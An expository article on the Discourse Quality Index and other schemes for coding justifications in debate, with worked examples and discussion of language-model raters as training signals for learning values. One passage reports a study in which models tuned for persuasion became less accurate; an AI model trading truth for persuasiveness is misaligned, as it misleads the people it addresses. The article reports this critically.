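# Measuring the quality of justifications: the Discourse Quality Index, language-model raters and their use as training signals

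## What these instruments measure and why they might help to teach values

The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) is a set of rules for scoring the reasons that people give in political debate. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the index and tried it out on a House of Commons debate about policy for women. A reader trained in the rules, called a coder, looks in each speech for a demand, meaning a proposal about what a government or group should or should not do. The coder then scores how fully the speaker justifies the demand, whether the justification appeals to the common good, how respectfully the speaker treats other people and their arguments, and a few other things. The DQI is the best known of several such coding schemes. Language models can now do a coder's work, so the scores might help an AI system learn what people value from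 the reasons they state.

### Deliberation and discourse ethics

Deliberation means making decisions by exchanging reasons. Much of political science assumes that legislators arrive with their preferences already formed and that a rule such as majority vote adds them up. Theorists of deliberation think that something important happens before the vote, when people listen to each other, justify their positions and sometimes change their minds. Steenbergen and colleagues call the first view "vote-centric" and the second "talk-centric". Not all talk is deliberation, though, because people also talk when they bargain, and then they exchange threats and promises.

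*Deliberative Politics in Action*, a study of four national legislatures by Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, opens with an example from each end of the scale. In the Swiss Council of States, René Rhinow, a German speaker, proposed writing freedom of language into the constitution, but withdrew the proposal for the sake of peace among the language groups after many French speakers objected. In a debate on abortion in the German Bundestag, Claus Jäger interrupted another member to say that the member deserved a slap in the face.

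The standard that puts Rhinow above Jäger comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026). His discourse ethics starts from the idea that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect can accept its consequences, including any bad side effects. That acceptance has to come through argument and can't be imposed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* uses the example of a snowy road to illustrate the difference between what Habermas calls communicative action and strategic action. Neighbours who talk the matter over and agree to take turns clearing the road are engaged in communicative action, because they offer each other reasons that they are free to reject. A rich recluse who gets the road cleared by hinting to the mayor that a campaign donation is in doubt offers no such reasons and is engaged in strategic action.

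Steenbergen and colleagues take six requirements from this theory. The first is open participation. Every competent person may join in, introduce any assertion and express attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may coerce them into silence. The second is justification. Speakers must give reasons for what they assert, though they can leave out obvious steps. The tighter the connection between premises and conclusion, the more useful the reasons are to everyone else. The third concerns the common good, which a speaker may understand either as the greatest good of the greatest number or as help for the least advantaged. Speakers may appeal to self-interest if they show that it is compatible with the common good or contributes to it.

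The fourth requirement is respect for the groups that a policy concerns, for the demands of other speakers and for their counterarguments. The fifth is that participants should aim at a consensus based on reasons, although an honest attempt at a compromise that all sides could accept is enough. The sixth is authenticity, which means that speakers should state their real preferences and not deceive others about their intentions.

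The six requirements describe an ideal. No parliament meets all of them, and Habermas did not expect one to. Steenbergen and colleagues built the DQI to measure how far a given debate falls short of that ideal.

The index covers five of the six. It leaves out authenticity because coders would have to compare a speaker's stated preferences with their true ones, which nobody can observe. Coders would have to guess, and their guesses might well be biased, for instance against politicians they already distrust. Steenbergen and colleagues list the omission as a limitation but do not think it spoils the index's fit with Habermas's theory. They suggest that coders record their impressions of a speaker's authenticity next to the codes.

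That is a reasonable choice for an instrument that has to work from transcripts, but the Rhinow case shows its drawback. Steiner and colleagues count his withdrawal as deliberative because he acted out of concern for language peace and was not trading his proposal for votes on some other matter. If he had privately made such a deal and then given exactly the same speech, the transcript and the codes would be the same.

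### Four things that the score leaves out

The score measures how well a speaker's stated reasons support the demand and how the speaker treats the people on the other side. A high score does not show that the speaker made a good case overall. Habermas held that a hearer can reject any utterance because it is false, because it is not right by the norms that apply, or because the speaker does not mean it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports doubts about whether there are exactly three such grounds, but a speaker can give full, orderly and courteous reasons and still fail on any of them.

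A justification can be complete even if its premises are false. Suppose a councillor wants to close the town's swimming pool. She says its new roof will cost four million, and that the same money would keep both of the town's clinics open. Her reason supports her demand, and she has made the connection clear. If the roof would in fact cost four hundred thousand, her justification would be just as complete, and a coder with only the transcript couldn't tell that her premise was false.

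Whether a conclusion is right is a separate question from how well it is justified. Someone who says only that slavery ought to be abolished is right but has justified nothing, and a long, carefully organised defence of slavery would still be wrong. Steenbergen and colleagues report the complaint that Habermas attends too much to procedure and too little to the substance of arguments, and they concede that the DQI does not code substance either. Habermas did think that good procedure bears on rightness. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a consensus reached under the right conditions tests a norm and does not guarantee that the norm is valid, and the test is mainly useful for exposing invalid norms. Steenbergen and colleagues deliberately left it to later research to find out whether better discourse leads to more just decisions in real legislatures.

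A message can also be persuasive without being well justified. A popular footballer who tells a crowd to vote for the new stadium may move more votes than an economist with two complete arguments against it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a related gap between persuasion and truth in three experiments, in which 76,977 people took part and 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Further training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and changes to the instructions by as much as 27 percent. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. The gains came from the models' ability to recall information quickly and use it effectively, so the less accurate messages may have looked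 better supported. The study did not score justifications, so it doesn't show how a DQI coder would have rated the messages, but it does rule out using persuasiveness as a measure of soundness.

The Discourse Quality Index omits authenticity, so a high score does not show that a speaker is sincere. A property developer might tell a planning meeting that a new block of flats will house nurses who cannot afford the town's rents. The justification may be complete, and it appeals to the interests of people who are badly off, but the developer may care only about the sale price. The developer's sincerity need not matter to the others at the meeting, who can weigh the reason on its merits whoever offers it, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to learn from the speech what the developer values.

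### Why learn from reasons at all

The usual methods for making AI systems behave as people want use people's preferences rather than their reasons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answers people favour, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. This method relies on a theory of choice. In the theory's most common form, the probability that a person picks option *c* is proportional to exp(β·E[U(*c*)]), where U is the person's utility, E[U(*c*)] is the expected utility of *c*, and β describes how dependably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. The theory represents everything the person cares about through U,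 which assigns a single number to each outcome.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this leaves out what matters most, which is why someone prefers one option to another. Mathematically, a preference is only an ordering of two options. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, as when someone picks a film because it seems artistic enough to be worth the evening. A system that stores only the ranking is therefore unlikely to predict how the person would judge a new option in a way they would endorse. Breaking the single number down into components such as "helpfulness" doesn't help much either. Judging whether an act was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act furthered it, and a number does not contain that reasoning. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) likewise objects that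 orderings represent what people prefer but not why.

A small example from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes the loss easier to see. Miriam gets a flu shot. A system that watches her choices may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, when all she wants is to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome *o* as

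V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ)

where r(*o*) is what the outcome is worth for its own sake and each Impact term is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value of some further outcome *x*ᵢ. Put in some invented numbers. Having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0, and she believes that the shot cuts her risk from 30 percent to 10 percent. Her expected value with respect to flu is then −3 without the shot and −1 with it, so the shot is worth 2 to her, although r is zero. If she learns that she is immune, its worth drops to nothing. A system that had stored the 2 without the reason would go on booking appointments.

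The argument has limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a learned reward works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving homework problems, where people readily trade one consideration against another. Their case is about systems with a much wider scope. The reasons people state may also differ from the reasons that moved them. Some psychologists hold that reasons typically justify actions rather than cause them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this does no harm if the aim is to find justified grounds for action. The reply seems right, but it means the system is learning what people can defend more than what drives them, so the quality of their justifications matters a great deal.

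People's values can also rest on false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it barely affects his health, and asks whether an AI should help him to smoke, but leaves the question open. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), which proposes an AI architecture that works with explicit reasons, defines normative reasons as facts that count in favour of an action. By that definition, the smoker's belief about his health is not a reason to smoke, because it is false. When people justify a choice in a debate, or in a box beside their answer, they are claiming to have a reason, and they may be wrong.

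If reasons are the data, we need a way to tell good reasons from bad ones. This is already a practical need. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method in which a language model condenses people's justifications for their preferences into a single principle for AI alignment. The prompt for that step asks for the general idea of each justification, so a careless justification is treated the same as a careful one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that without a theory of normative reasoning, we can check whether an AI system reasons correctly only by comparing its judgments with human ones, which are often wrong. They turn to formal systems for help, such as methods that compute which arguments in a set remain acceptable, given which arguments attack which.

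Coding schemes like the DQI work directly on ordinary speech. A coder follows a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules, and does not need to translate the text into logic first. A high code might distinguish a person who has given a reason and connected it to a demand from one who has only stated a wish, but given the four gaps just described, it could not show that the reason is good in every sense.

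Reliability is the extent to which independent coders, or language models rating in their place, give the same text the same code. Validity is the extent to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. Steenbergen and colleagues sought reliability through specific instructions and a focus on observable behaviour, and validity by tying the codes to a single theory of deliberation. Using the scores to teach values might mean turning them into a reward signal, the number that a training process pushes a model to raise.

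## Choosing an instrument and preparing the text

Before scoring a debate, a researcher has to choose a coding scheme and divide the record into extracts for coders to score. Both choices affect the results. A scheme with no code for the common good provides no way to record appeals to it, and a short extract can make an argument look unfinished by leaving out parts that a longer one would include.

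### The available schemes

Steenbergen and colleagues knew of two earlier attempts to measure the quality of discourse, both German. In 1997 Jürgen Gerhards studied the abortion debate in two newspapers. He measured how representative the people in the articles were, how respectfully they treated each other (on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative), whether they justified their claims, and how many values they invoked and how well they integrated them. Steenbergen and colleagues find his yes-or-no code for justification crude, and they object that he mixes up justification with consensus building and leaves out the common good. They had also found that coders struggle to apply a five-point scale of respect reliably when positive and negative remarks differ only subtly, so the DQI uses fewer codes.

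Katharina Holzinger's 2001 study followed a mediation over building an incinerator in the district of Neuss, through nine meetings between March and August 1992. She used speech act theory, which treats utterances as actions such as promising or threatening, to classify words and groups of words as signs of either arguing or bargaining, and then counted them. This method suits a negotiation, where the main task is to distinguish arguing from bargaining, but a count of arguing words doesn't show whether any single argument is complete. Steenbergen and colleagues' main criticism of both studies is that neither tested reliability.

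The Discourse Quality Index has seven indicators: participation, level of justification, content of justification, respect toward groups, respect toward the demands of others, respect toward counterarguments, and constructive politics.

A coding scheme designed for parliamentarians, who are practised speakers, may fit other people badly. In *Measuring Deliberation's Content*, Stromer-Galley (2007) designed one for ordinary citizens. She tried it on recordings of 23 groups of Pittsburgh residents who spoke online about what to do with the city's half-empty schools. Her coders looked for reasoned opinions, the sources behind them, disagreement, equality of participation, staying on topic, and engagement with other participants.

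An opinion counts as reasoned in this scheme if the speaker elaborates on it in any way, such as with a statistic, story, definition or analogy. Stromer-Galley did not count reasons, which she thought exceedingly difficult in open-ended conversation, or judge how good or accurate they were. Of the 3,482 opinions in her data, 84 percent came with some elaboration. Because the standard is so low, we can't infer from this figure how many of those speakers would have done well on the DQI.

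Stromer-Galley's source codes are more informative. Speakers supported their views with personal stories 1,020 times and with the briefing documents 613 times, compared with 194 references to what other participants had said and 88 to the mass media. The 2003 DQI does not record these sources. It also would not show that a group had strayed from its topic, because its coders set off-topic remarks aside. Stromer-Galley found that her participants often reasoned about something other than what they had come to discuss.

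The DQI's makers later moved somewhat closer to her approach. André Bächtiger and three colleagues revised the index in 2009, and the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Bachtiger* lists the new codes. They split the top level of justification in two, so that a speaker can reach it by giving several complete justifications or by exploring one in depth from various viewpoints. They measured equality by each person's share of the talk and added a code for whether speakers refer to each other's arguments. They also had coders look for forms of talk that Habermas's theory had treated as marginal, including storytelling, for which they borrowed Stromer-Galley's source codes, and threats and promises in negotiations.

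*Newest version of Discourse Quality Index (DQI)* (Steiner, 2012) adapts the index for experiments with ordinary citizens. Coders time each contribution in minutes and seconds and note whether the speaker shows signs of feeling constrained by other people's private conversations, faces or yawns. To judge this, they need to have been in the room or have a video. The 2003 index does not cover gesture or tone of voice, a limitation that Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge. Stromer-Galley had her coders listen to the recording as they read the transcript, because the speaker's voice often showed how to code a remark.

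All these schemes score what people say. Scudder (2022), in *Measuring Democratic Listening*, argues that deliberation also requires listening, and that existing measures, including the DQI, assess listening only through responses. Such measures cannot distinguish someone who thinks about an objection for a week without replying from someone who didn't listen. Her Listening Quality Index combines several signs of listening on a lexical scale, in which the components are ranked and a high score on a later one cannot make up for failure on an earlier one.

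Any index will probably have some difficulty measuring listening, because it happens inside people's heads. Choucair (2025), in *Mapping and Measuring Listening in Public Communication Settings*, divides listening into attentiveness, openness and responsiveness. He accepts that two people in conversation can listen without replying immediately, but thinks a response is often the only way to check whether an institution has listened.

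The last scheme, from computer science, is a taxonomy of argument quality that Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues published in 2017. Developers of automatic argument raters have used it widely since. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025), in *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory*, explain its main division. Logical quality is the degree to which an argument's premises support its conclusion. Dialectical quality depends on whether the people on the other side could rationally accept the premises, and rhetorical quality on whether the argument persuades. They give the example of an orange with an "organic" sticker. The sticker gives most shoppers a good reason to expect fewer pesticides, but it will not convince someone who thinks the food industry always lies, so the same argument's dialectical quality varies with its audience.

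| Scheme | What it scores | Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerhards (1997) | Range of actors, respect, presence of a justification, use of values | Actors and claims in newspaper articles | The common good; how complete a justification is |
| Holzinger (2001) | Amount of arguing and bargaining | Words and groups of words | Most aspects of respect and the common good |
| DQI (2003) | The seven indicators above | A speech, if it contains a demand | Sincerity, truth, tone of voice, most questions, off-topic talk |
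| Stromer-Galley (2007) | Elaboration, sources, disagreement, equality, topic, engagement | A thought | Number and quality of reasons |
| Revised DQI (2009 and 2012) | Most of the DQI, plus interactivity, stories, threats and promises, speaking time | A speech act | Sincerity |
| Argument-quality taxonomy (2017) | Logical, dialectical and rhetorical quality | A statement, an argument or a whole argumentation | Dialectical quality, when the argument has no context |
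| Listening Quality Index (2022) | Degrees of listening | Participants' behaviour in one forum | Listening that leaves no outward sign |

The Deliberative Reason Index is not in the table because it scores groups and not texts.

The 2003 DQI has two advantages for learning values from stated reasons. It grades how completely a speaker connects reasons to a demand, whereas Gerhards and Stromer-Galley record only whether the speaker offered any support. It also codes separately whose interests the reasons appeal to, so the codes show when a speaker argues thoroughly for a selfish policy. Its weakness is that it does not record where reasons come from, but a researcher could add Stromer-Galley's source codes, since nothing in either scheme prevents this.

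### What counts as one piece of text

The DQI's unit is the speech, meaning whatever one person says at one point in the debate. If the same person speaks again later, the coder treats it as a new speech, even if the codes are the same. An interruption also counts as a speech. Steiner's version adds that a speaker who continues after an interruption of a few seconds has made only one speech act, so a ten-minute speech with three brief interruptions yields four units, one for the speaker and three for the interrupters. A coder who began a new unit each time the speaker resumed would get seven, and the speaker would count four times instead of once in any average.

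Within a speech, the coder scores only the parts that contain a demand, which is a claim about what ought to be done. Steenbergen and colleagues chose demands because such claims are the main concern of discourse ethics. If a debate covers several issues, each a series of related demands, the coder treats each issue separately. In the Commons debate on women, which lasted about five hours, the two coders found 56 speeches containing a demand and agreed on every one.

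The coders' agreement is a little surprising, because identifying a demand can take some interpretation. Margaret Hodge complained that the previous government had put a man in charge of representing women's issues, and the coders took this as a demand that female politicians should do the job. Jacqui Lait asked a colleague whether people who needed no receipts for a childcare allowance might spend the money on washing machines, and the coders read this question as a demand for receipts. So the rule discards questions only when they ask for clarification and propose nothing.

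A turn that Stromer-Galley made up to explain her scheme shows how much this discards. A participant called Sarah says hello, gives her name, supports two of the proposals for the schools, complains that she has trouble hearing the others, asks the moderator for help and says thank you. Stromer-Galley's unit is the thought, an utterance that expresses one idea on a topic, and a new thought begins when the topic or the type of talk changes. She divides Sarah's turn into four thoughts and keeps them all in the data. A DQI coder would keep the support for the proposals and drop the rest. Steenbergen and colleagues advise coders to note irrelevant parts, particularly those that contain friendly or unfriendly remarks, but the notes don't enter the score.

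Losing the greeting does little harm, but losing the complaint might matter, since someone who can't hear the others can't answer them. Stromer-Galley also treats a genuine question as a sign that people are engaging with each other. More seriously, a system that learned only from coded text would miss statements that reveal people's values but that coders don't read as demands. Suppose a woman tells a planning meeting only that her son's asthma gets worse when lorries idle outside their flat. Unless the coder reads a demand into her words, she gets no score, while a man who says only "build the road" gets a low one, even though she has revealed far more about what she cares about.

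### Longer and shorter units

Some records do not divide neatly into speeches. In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) used language models to score 100 transcripts of committee meetings in the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. The median turn was ten words long, which hardly leaves room for a demand and a reason, so the researchers cut the transcripts into segments of up to 1,500 words without splitting any turn. The models scored each of the resulting 700 segments on each indicator, and the researchers averaged the scores over the whole meeting.

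The DQI's rules were not written for segments with more than one speaker, and coding such segments can raise the justification score even though nobody argued more fully. In an invented example, Ana gives one complete justification for opening the library on Sundays, and Ben then gives one complete justification for keeping it shut. A speech needs two complete justifications to reach the top code, and these may support different demands. Neither speech reaches the top code on its own, but the exchange does if it is coded as a single segment.

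Shorter units can instead lower the justification code, because they can separate a demand from its reason. In a group chat, Ana might send "Open the library on Sundays" as one message and give her reason in the next, "Students would have somewhere quiet to revise, so they would do better in their exams". A strict coder gives the first message the lowest code for justification and drops the second because it contains no explicit demand. A more generous coder would find an implicit demand in the second, so the codebook needs to specify in advance whether implicit demands count.

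Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, faced this problem in an experiment with 1,173 people in 391 three-person chat groups. Some participants first discussed the policy with a chatbot that asked questions and offered no opinions, while others reflected alone in writing or watched an unrelated video. A language model then scored every chat message on an adapted DQI. The adapted index kept a message if any part was relevant to the policy discussion, a looser test than requiring a demand, and replaced the participation indicator with one for engagement. The researchers added up each message's codes and averaged the totals within each group.

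Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video. The looser filter seems right for chat, where people spread one argument over several lines. But averaging over messages can give groups that write fewer, longer messages higher scores than groups that make the same points in fragments, so message length is worth checking before attributing a difference to better reasoning.

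It is still unclear how much the unit matters in practice. The six models in the Knesset study agreed less when applying the DQI than when applying any of the codebooks written by a language model. Their agreement on level of justification was 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Shizgal and colleagues chose long segments to capture exchanges between speakers, and they acknowledge that such segments may add noise and are harder to judge against specific criteria. They did not score the same transcripts speech by speech, however, so it is not known whether segment length lowered agreement.

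Some researchers think that any unit with a single author is too small. In *Improving the Operationalization and Measurement of Deliberative Quality by Analyzing Interactions*, Berk, Tomas-Valiente Jorda and colleagues point out that theorists treat deliberative quality as a property of whole interactions, whereas earlier measures score each speech or comment on its own. In *Four Parameters for Measuring Democratic Deliberation*, Fleuß, Helbig and Schaal (2018) argue that the DQI works for single forums, but that the quality of a whole political system also depends on how its forums affect each other, which adding up their scores will miss. For example, a parliament might debate a transport bill well even though none of its members has read what a citizens' panel concluded about it.

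The objection is sound, but it is less serious for the DQI than it may seem, because coders can read more text than they score. Both coders of the Commons debate had to read all of it, since the index scores respect toward counterarguments only if someone has raised a counterargument or the speaker anticipates one. Ivanova and Gubelmann also argue, on theoretical grounds, that nobody can judge the dialectical quality of an isolated argument. A person or language model scoring a single online comment should therefore have the thread it came from.

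### Four statements about bus fares

Suppose a city council holds a public meeting on whether to abolish bus fares. Four people speak, in this order. Italics mark the demand in each statement.

- A: *Make buses free.* Fares keep people without cars from jobs, so free travel would let them take work. Fewer people would drive, which means cleaner air for the whole city. The worry about the budget is a fair one.
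- B: *Keep fares.* They pay for a third of the service, so dropping them would mean fewer buses. Free rides would draw people who now walk, which slows travel for the whole city. The point about people without cars is a fair one.
- C: *Make buses free.* My mother walks home in the rain because she cannot pay.
- D: *Make buses free.* Riders would save money, so they would be better off. Shops would sell more, because riders would have money to spend. That is best for society. I admire bus riders, and I value every concern raised.

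B wants nothing to change, but "keep fares" is still a demand that the council not abolish them. The other sentences contain no further demands, only predictions about what free buses would do, descriptions of someone's situation and responses to other people. The coder still keeps these sentences because they are part of the speaker's case on the issue.

The minutes of a real meeting would contain other questions and remarks. The coder leaves out those that make no demand, such as a question about which routes the plan covers or a remark that the hall is cold. If someone asks whether the mayor agrees that nurses on night shifts deserve free buses, the coder keeps the question because it contains a demand.

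The choice of scheme affects how these speakers are coded. Gerhards's yes-or-no code would put A and C in the same category because both give a reason. Stromer-Galley's coders would also record an elaborated opinion for each, but would add that C's support is a personal story. Context also matters, because B's last sentence answers A, and a coder who saw only B would have to guess whose point about people without cars B was conceding.

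The four statements total 134 words, and one segment of the size used for the Knesset could hold eleven times that much text. If a coder scored the statements as one block, a single set of codes would cover two opposite demands, and the fuller arguments around C would hide how little support C gives for the demand.

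## Scoring how fully a claim is justified

Once coders have found the demand in a speech, they look at what reasons the speaker gives for it and whether the speaker connects them to the demand. They record the result as the level of justification, a code from 0 to 3. Steenbergen and colleagues define the four levels using X for what the speaker wants done or not done and Y for the reason.

- 0, no justification: the speaker says only that X should or should not happen.
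- 1, inferior justification: the speaker gives Y but does not connect it to X, or offers nothing except illustrations.
- 2, qualified justification: the speaker explains why X would contribute to Y or detract from it.
- 3, sophisticated justification: the speaker gives at least two complete justifications, either for one demand or for two different ones.

The code reflects the best-justified parts of a speech. One complete justification earns a 2 even if the speaker draws several other conclusions with little support. A long speech therefore has more chances than a short one to earn a high code.

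### Four speeches from the Commons

The House of Commons debate on women of 27 February 1998 included all four levels. Cheryl Gillan, a Conservative, asked the Labour government for a firm commitment to keep supporting "fair play for women", an exercise based on the work of a Welsh organisation that promotes equal opportunities in employment. She gave no reason, and the coders doubted that it would have been obvious to other members, so they gave her a 0.

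Jacqui Lait's question about childcare receipts and washing machines got a 1. She suggested that people would spend the allowance frivolously, but the coders found no argument or evidence for this. David Rendel, a Liberal Democrat, got a 2 for his argument for separate taxation of men and women. He said that abused women sometimes find it hard to leave home, and that separate taxation would help give them the courage to go. Beverly Hughes, of Labour, got a 3 for her argument that family-friendly employment policies should cover fathers as well as mothers. She gave three complete justifications, one more than a 3 requires. She said that some parents want to look after their own children, that juggling work and childcare gets much harder with two or three children, and that many children benefit from spending the day with their father.

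The line between 1 and 2 is less firm than these examples suggest. Lait's missing link is easy to supply, since receipts would stop people from spending the money on other things. She gave no evidence that anyone would spend it that way, but a 2 does not require evidence, and Rendel offered none for his claim about courage. Hughes explained her first reason even less, leaving her listeners to work out how employment policy would help parents who want to be at home. According to the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki, a 1 in the revised index of 2009 means that the link is tenuous, which fits Lait better than saying she made no link at all. The two coders agreed less often on this code than on any other in the index, which is not very surprising given how unclear the line is.

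### Coding the statements about bus fares

The coder lists the reasons given by each of the four speakers at the council meeting and looks for a link between each reason and the demand.

| Speaker and demand | Reason | Link to the demand | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: make buses free | People without cars could take jobs | Fares now keep them from jobs | Yes |
| A: make buses free | The city would have cleaner air | Fewer people would drive | Yes |
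| B: keep fares | Without fares there would be fewer buses | Fares pay for a third of the service | Yes |
| B: keep fares | Without fares travel would be slower | Free rides would draw people who now walk | Yes |
| C: make buses free | The speaker's mother walks home in the rain | One case only | No |
| D: make buses free | Riders would be better off | They would save money | Yes |
| D: make buses free | Shops would sell more | Riders would have money to spend | Yes |

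A, B and D each give two complete justifications and get a 3, while C gets a 1. A's point about clean air assumes that drivers would switch to the free buses, but A never says so. Anyone at a meeting about bus fares would infer that step, so the coder counts the link as complete. B likewise leaves out the obvious step that extra passengers would crowd the buses and delay them at stops.

C is harder to code. It earns a 1 because illustrations alone earn a 1, and C supports a demand about a whole city with a single case. A generous coder might call the inference complete, since the mother walks because she cannot pay and a free bus would get her home dry. C could have reached a 2 by adding that many people in the city walk because they can't afford the fare, and that free buses would carry them.

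D gets the same code as A, although its reasons have much less substance. Both come from the same saving, and D does not mention that someone has to replace the fare money. If the council raised that money through a local tax on the riders, they might be no better off and the shops might sell nothing extra. A coder who noticed this would still have to give D a 3, because each inference is complete.

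### Breadth and depth

On the 2003 scale, a speaker can move from 2 to 3 only by giving another complete justification. Suppose a fifth speaker at the meeting makes only A's point about jobs but spends ten minutes on it. She says how many households have no car and which employers they can't reach, describes what happened when a neighbouring town cut its fares, and explains why a discount card for the unemployed would not work as well. If the coder treats this as one justification, the speaker gets a 2 and ranks below D, whose justifications took only two sentences.

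The 2009 revision fixes this by giving breadth and depth separate top codes. The wiki's summary describes depth as examining a problem in a "quasi-scientific way". The speaker on jobs would now reach the top level, but she would be coded for depth and D for breadth. The revision doesn't correct D's score, however, because two thin justifications still count as breadth.

### How much support a complete link gives

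In *Assessing the epistemic quality of democratic decision-making*, Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer (2017) break down Rendel's argument to see how well it supports his conclusion. His argument, in outline, is as follows.

1. Abused women sometimes find it difficult to leave home.
2. Separate taxation encourages them to leave.
3. Therefore the state should tax men and women separately.

The argument needs the premise that helping these women to leave is good. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer grant it because hardly anyone would dispute it, but they still find the support weak. The effect might be small, and separate taxation might damage other things that people value. Rendel would need a further premise that no other effect is bad enough to outweigh the benefit. A speech that scores 3 can have the same weakness, because a 3 differs from a 2 only in the number of reasons given, so two weak reasons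 can score higher than one strong one.

This criticism of the scale is fair, but it is a little harsh on Rendel. He offered his argument to a colleague as "a further point" about taxation, so he was adding one consideration to a case rather than trying to settle it. Opponents in a debate can raise the bad effects themselves, and if coders required every speaker to rule out all of them in advance, very few speeches would score above a 1. Still, a 2 or a 3 shows only that the speaker has connected at least one consideration to the demand, not that the speaker's reasons are weighty.

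Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer propose that coders reconstruct each argument, identify its type and then judge it by the standards for that type. A deductive argument is either valid or not. For inductive and practical arguments, coders would have to decide how good the type is and how well the speaker has used it. An argument from consequences, such as Rendel's, ranks above an argument from threat, which considers only bad outcomes. An argument from waste ranks lower still, for example that a council must finish a tram line because it has already spent so much on it. On this view, Rendel chose a respectable type of argument but used it badly by leaving out the other consequences. Coders could draw on informal logic, where researchers have catalogued some 60 types of argument with critical questions for each. But Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer concede that no natural scale shows how much better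 one type is than another, and the work would take much longer than counting links.

Neither their method nor the DQI tests whether premises are true. The councillor who was wrong about the cost of the swimming pool's roof would still get a 2 on the DQI. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer accept this because people who disagree about a policy usually disagree about some of the facts and values too, and a measure that depended on settling those disputes would be as controversial as the policy. They regard adequate support as necessary for reaching right decisions reliably, rather than by luck as in a coin toss, but not as sufficient.

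DQI coders do not judge relevance either, beyond checking that X would affect Y. "Close the library, because then the caretaker won't have to climb the stairs" contains a complete inference and gets a 2, although hardly anyone would consider sparing the caretaker the stairs a serious reason to close a library. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) still list "substantive argumentative quality" among the index's blind spots.

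### Steps that speakers leave out

Speakers may leave out obvious steps, but Steenbergen and colleagues tell coders to count an unstated link only if it is beyond reasonable doubt that all participants understand it.

This makes the code depend on who is present. Suppose a man at a village meeting says, "Keep the Mill Lane school open. The bridge closes in March." Everyone there knows that the children would have to cross the bridge to reach the next school, so his justification is complete and deserves a 2. A coder from another town, working from the minutes, doesn't know why the bridge matters and gives him a 1. And if one family at the meeting moved to the village last week and doesn't know the route, he would get a 1 anyway under a strict reading of "all the participants."

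Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer borrow a distinction that can help with such cases. A "used" premise is one that the speaker meant but did not state, while a "needed" premise is one that would make the argument sound, whether or not the speaker had it in mind. They would let coders add only used premises when reconstructing an argument. Rendel surely meant that it is good for abused women to get away, but nothing he said shows that he had considered the side effects of changing the tax system. The distinction helps stop coders from filling the gaps for a speaker who seems clever and then giving the speaker credit for the result. However, it tests what the speaker meant, whereas the DQI's rule concerns what the audience understood, and a speaker may well have a link in mind that half the audience misses.

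The rule fits quick conversation less well. *Deliberative Transformative Moments* (Jaramillo and Steiner, 2014) describes 28 discussions held in 2008 among 342 former Colombian guerrillas and paramilitaries about how the two sides could live together in peace. One group was considering what to do with rapists and had mentioned the death penalty, life in prison and castration. Bernard, an ex-paramilitary, suggested helping them to change their behaviour instead. Arturo, an ex-guerrilla, then said one word, "rehabilitation". The DQI would give him low codes on most indicators, although he had clarified a former enemy's idea by giving the group the proper term for it.

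Jaramillo and Steiner want to supplement the DQI, not replace it. For each contribution, they judge whether it keeps the discussion at a high or low level or moves it from one to the other. They judged that Arturo's word kept it high. This method suits discussions in which several people build an argument together, but it does not measure how well any one person justified a demand.

### Stories and formal style

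C's low code illustrates a concern that critics of deliberation had before the DQI existed. Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young argued that the norms of deliberation favour people who already have social advantages. As Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) summarise the argument in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, logical deduction and appeals to general principles are more typical of men and privileged groups, while women, cultural minorities and less privileged people more often speak in tentative, figurative or emotional ways. The sociologist Basil Bernstein had earlier claimed that working-class people tend to use simpler and more repetitive speech than the middle class.

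If the critics are right, the level of justification partly measures schooling. A tenant who describes the mould on her child's bedroom wall may score 1, because she has given only an illustration. Her landlord scores 2 for explaining that compulsory repairs would raise rents. Letting speakers reach the top level through depth may increase the effect of schooling, since a "quasi-scientific" examination of a problem comes more easily to people who have been to university.

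The evidence is mixed. Gerber and colleagues applied an updated DQI to EuroPolis, an event in Brussels in May 2009 where citizens from across the European Union discussed policy in small groups. Some participants scored high on every standard, but working-class participants were less likely to do so. Earlier studies of citizens' discussions generally found no large differences by social position. The EuroPolis result also covers several standards at once, including respect and concern for the common good, so it does not show that the justification scale itself is biased. The cause of the gap also cannot be determined from the scores alone. Coders may have undervalued the way working-class participants argued, or those participants may have had less practice at arguing, which Gerber and colleagues regard as an ability that anyone can develop. The gap matters in either case, because participants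 changed their opinions more often when the discussions contained rational justification.

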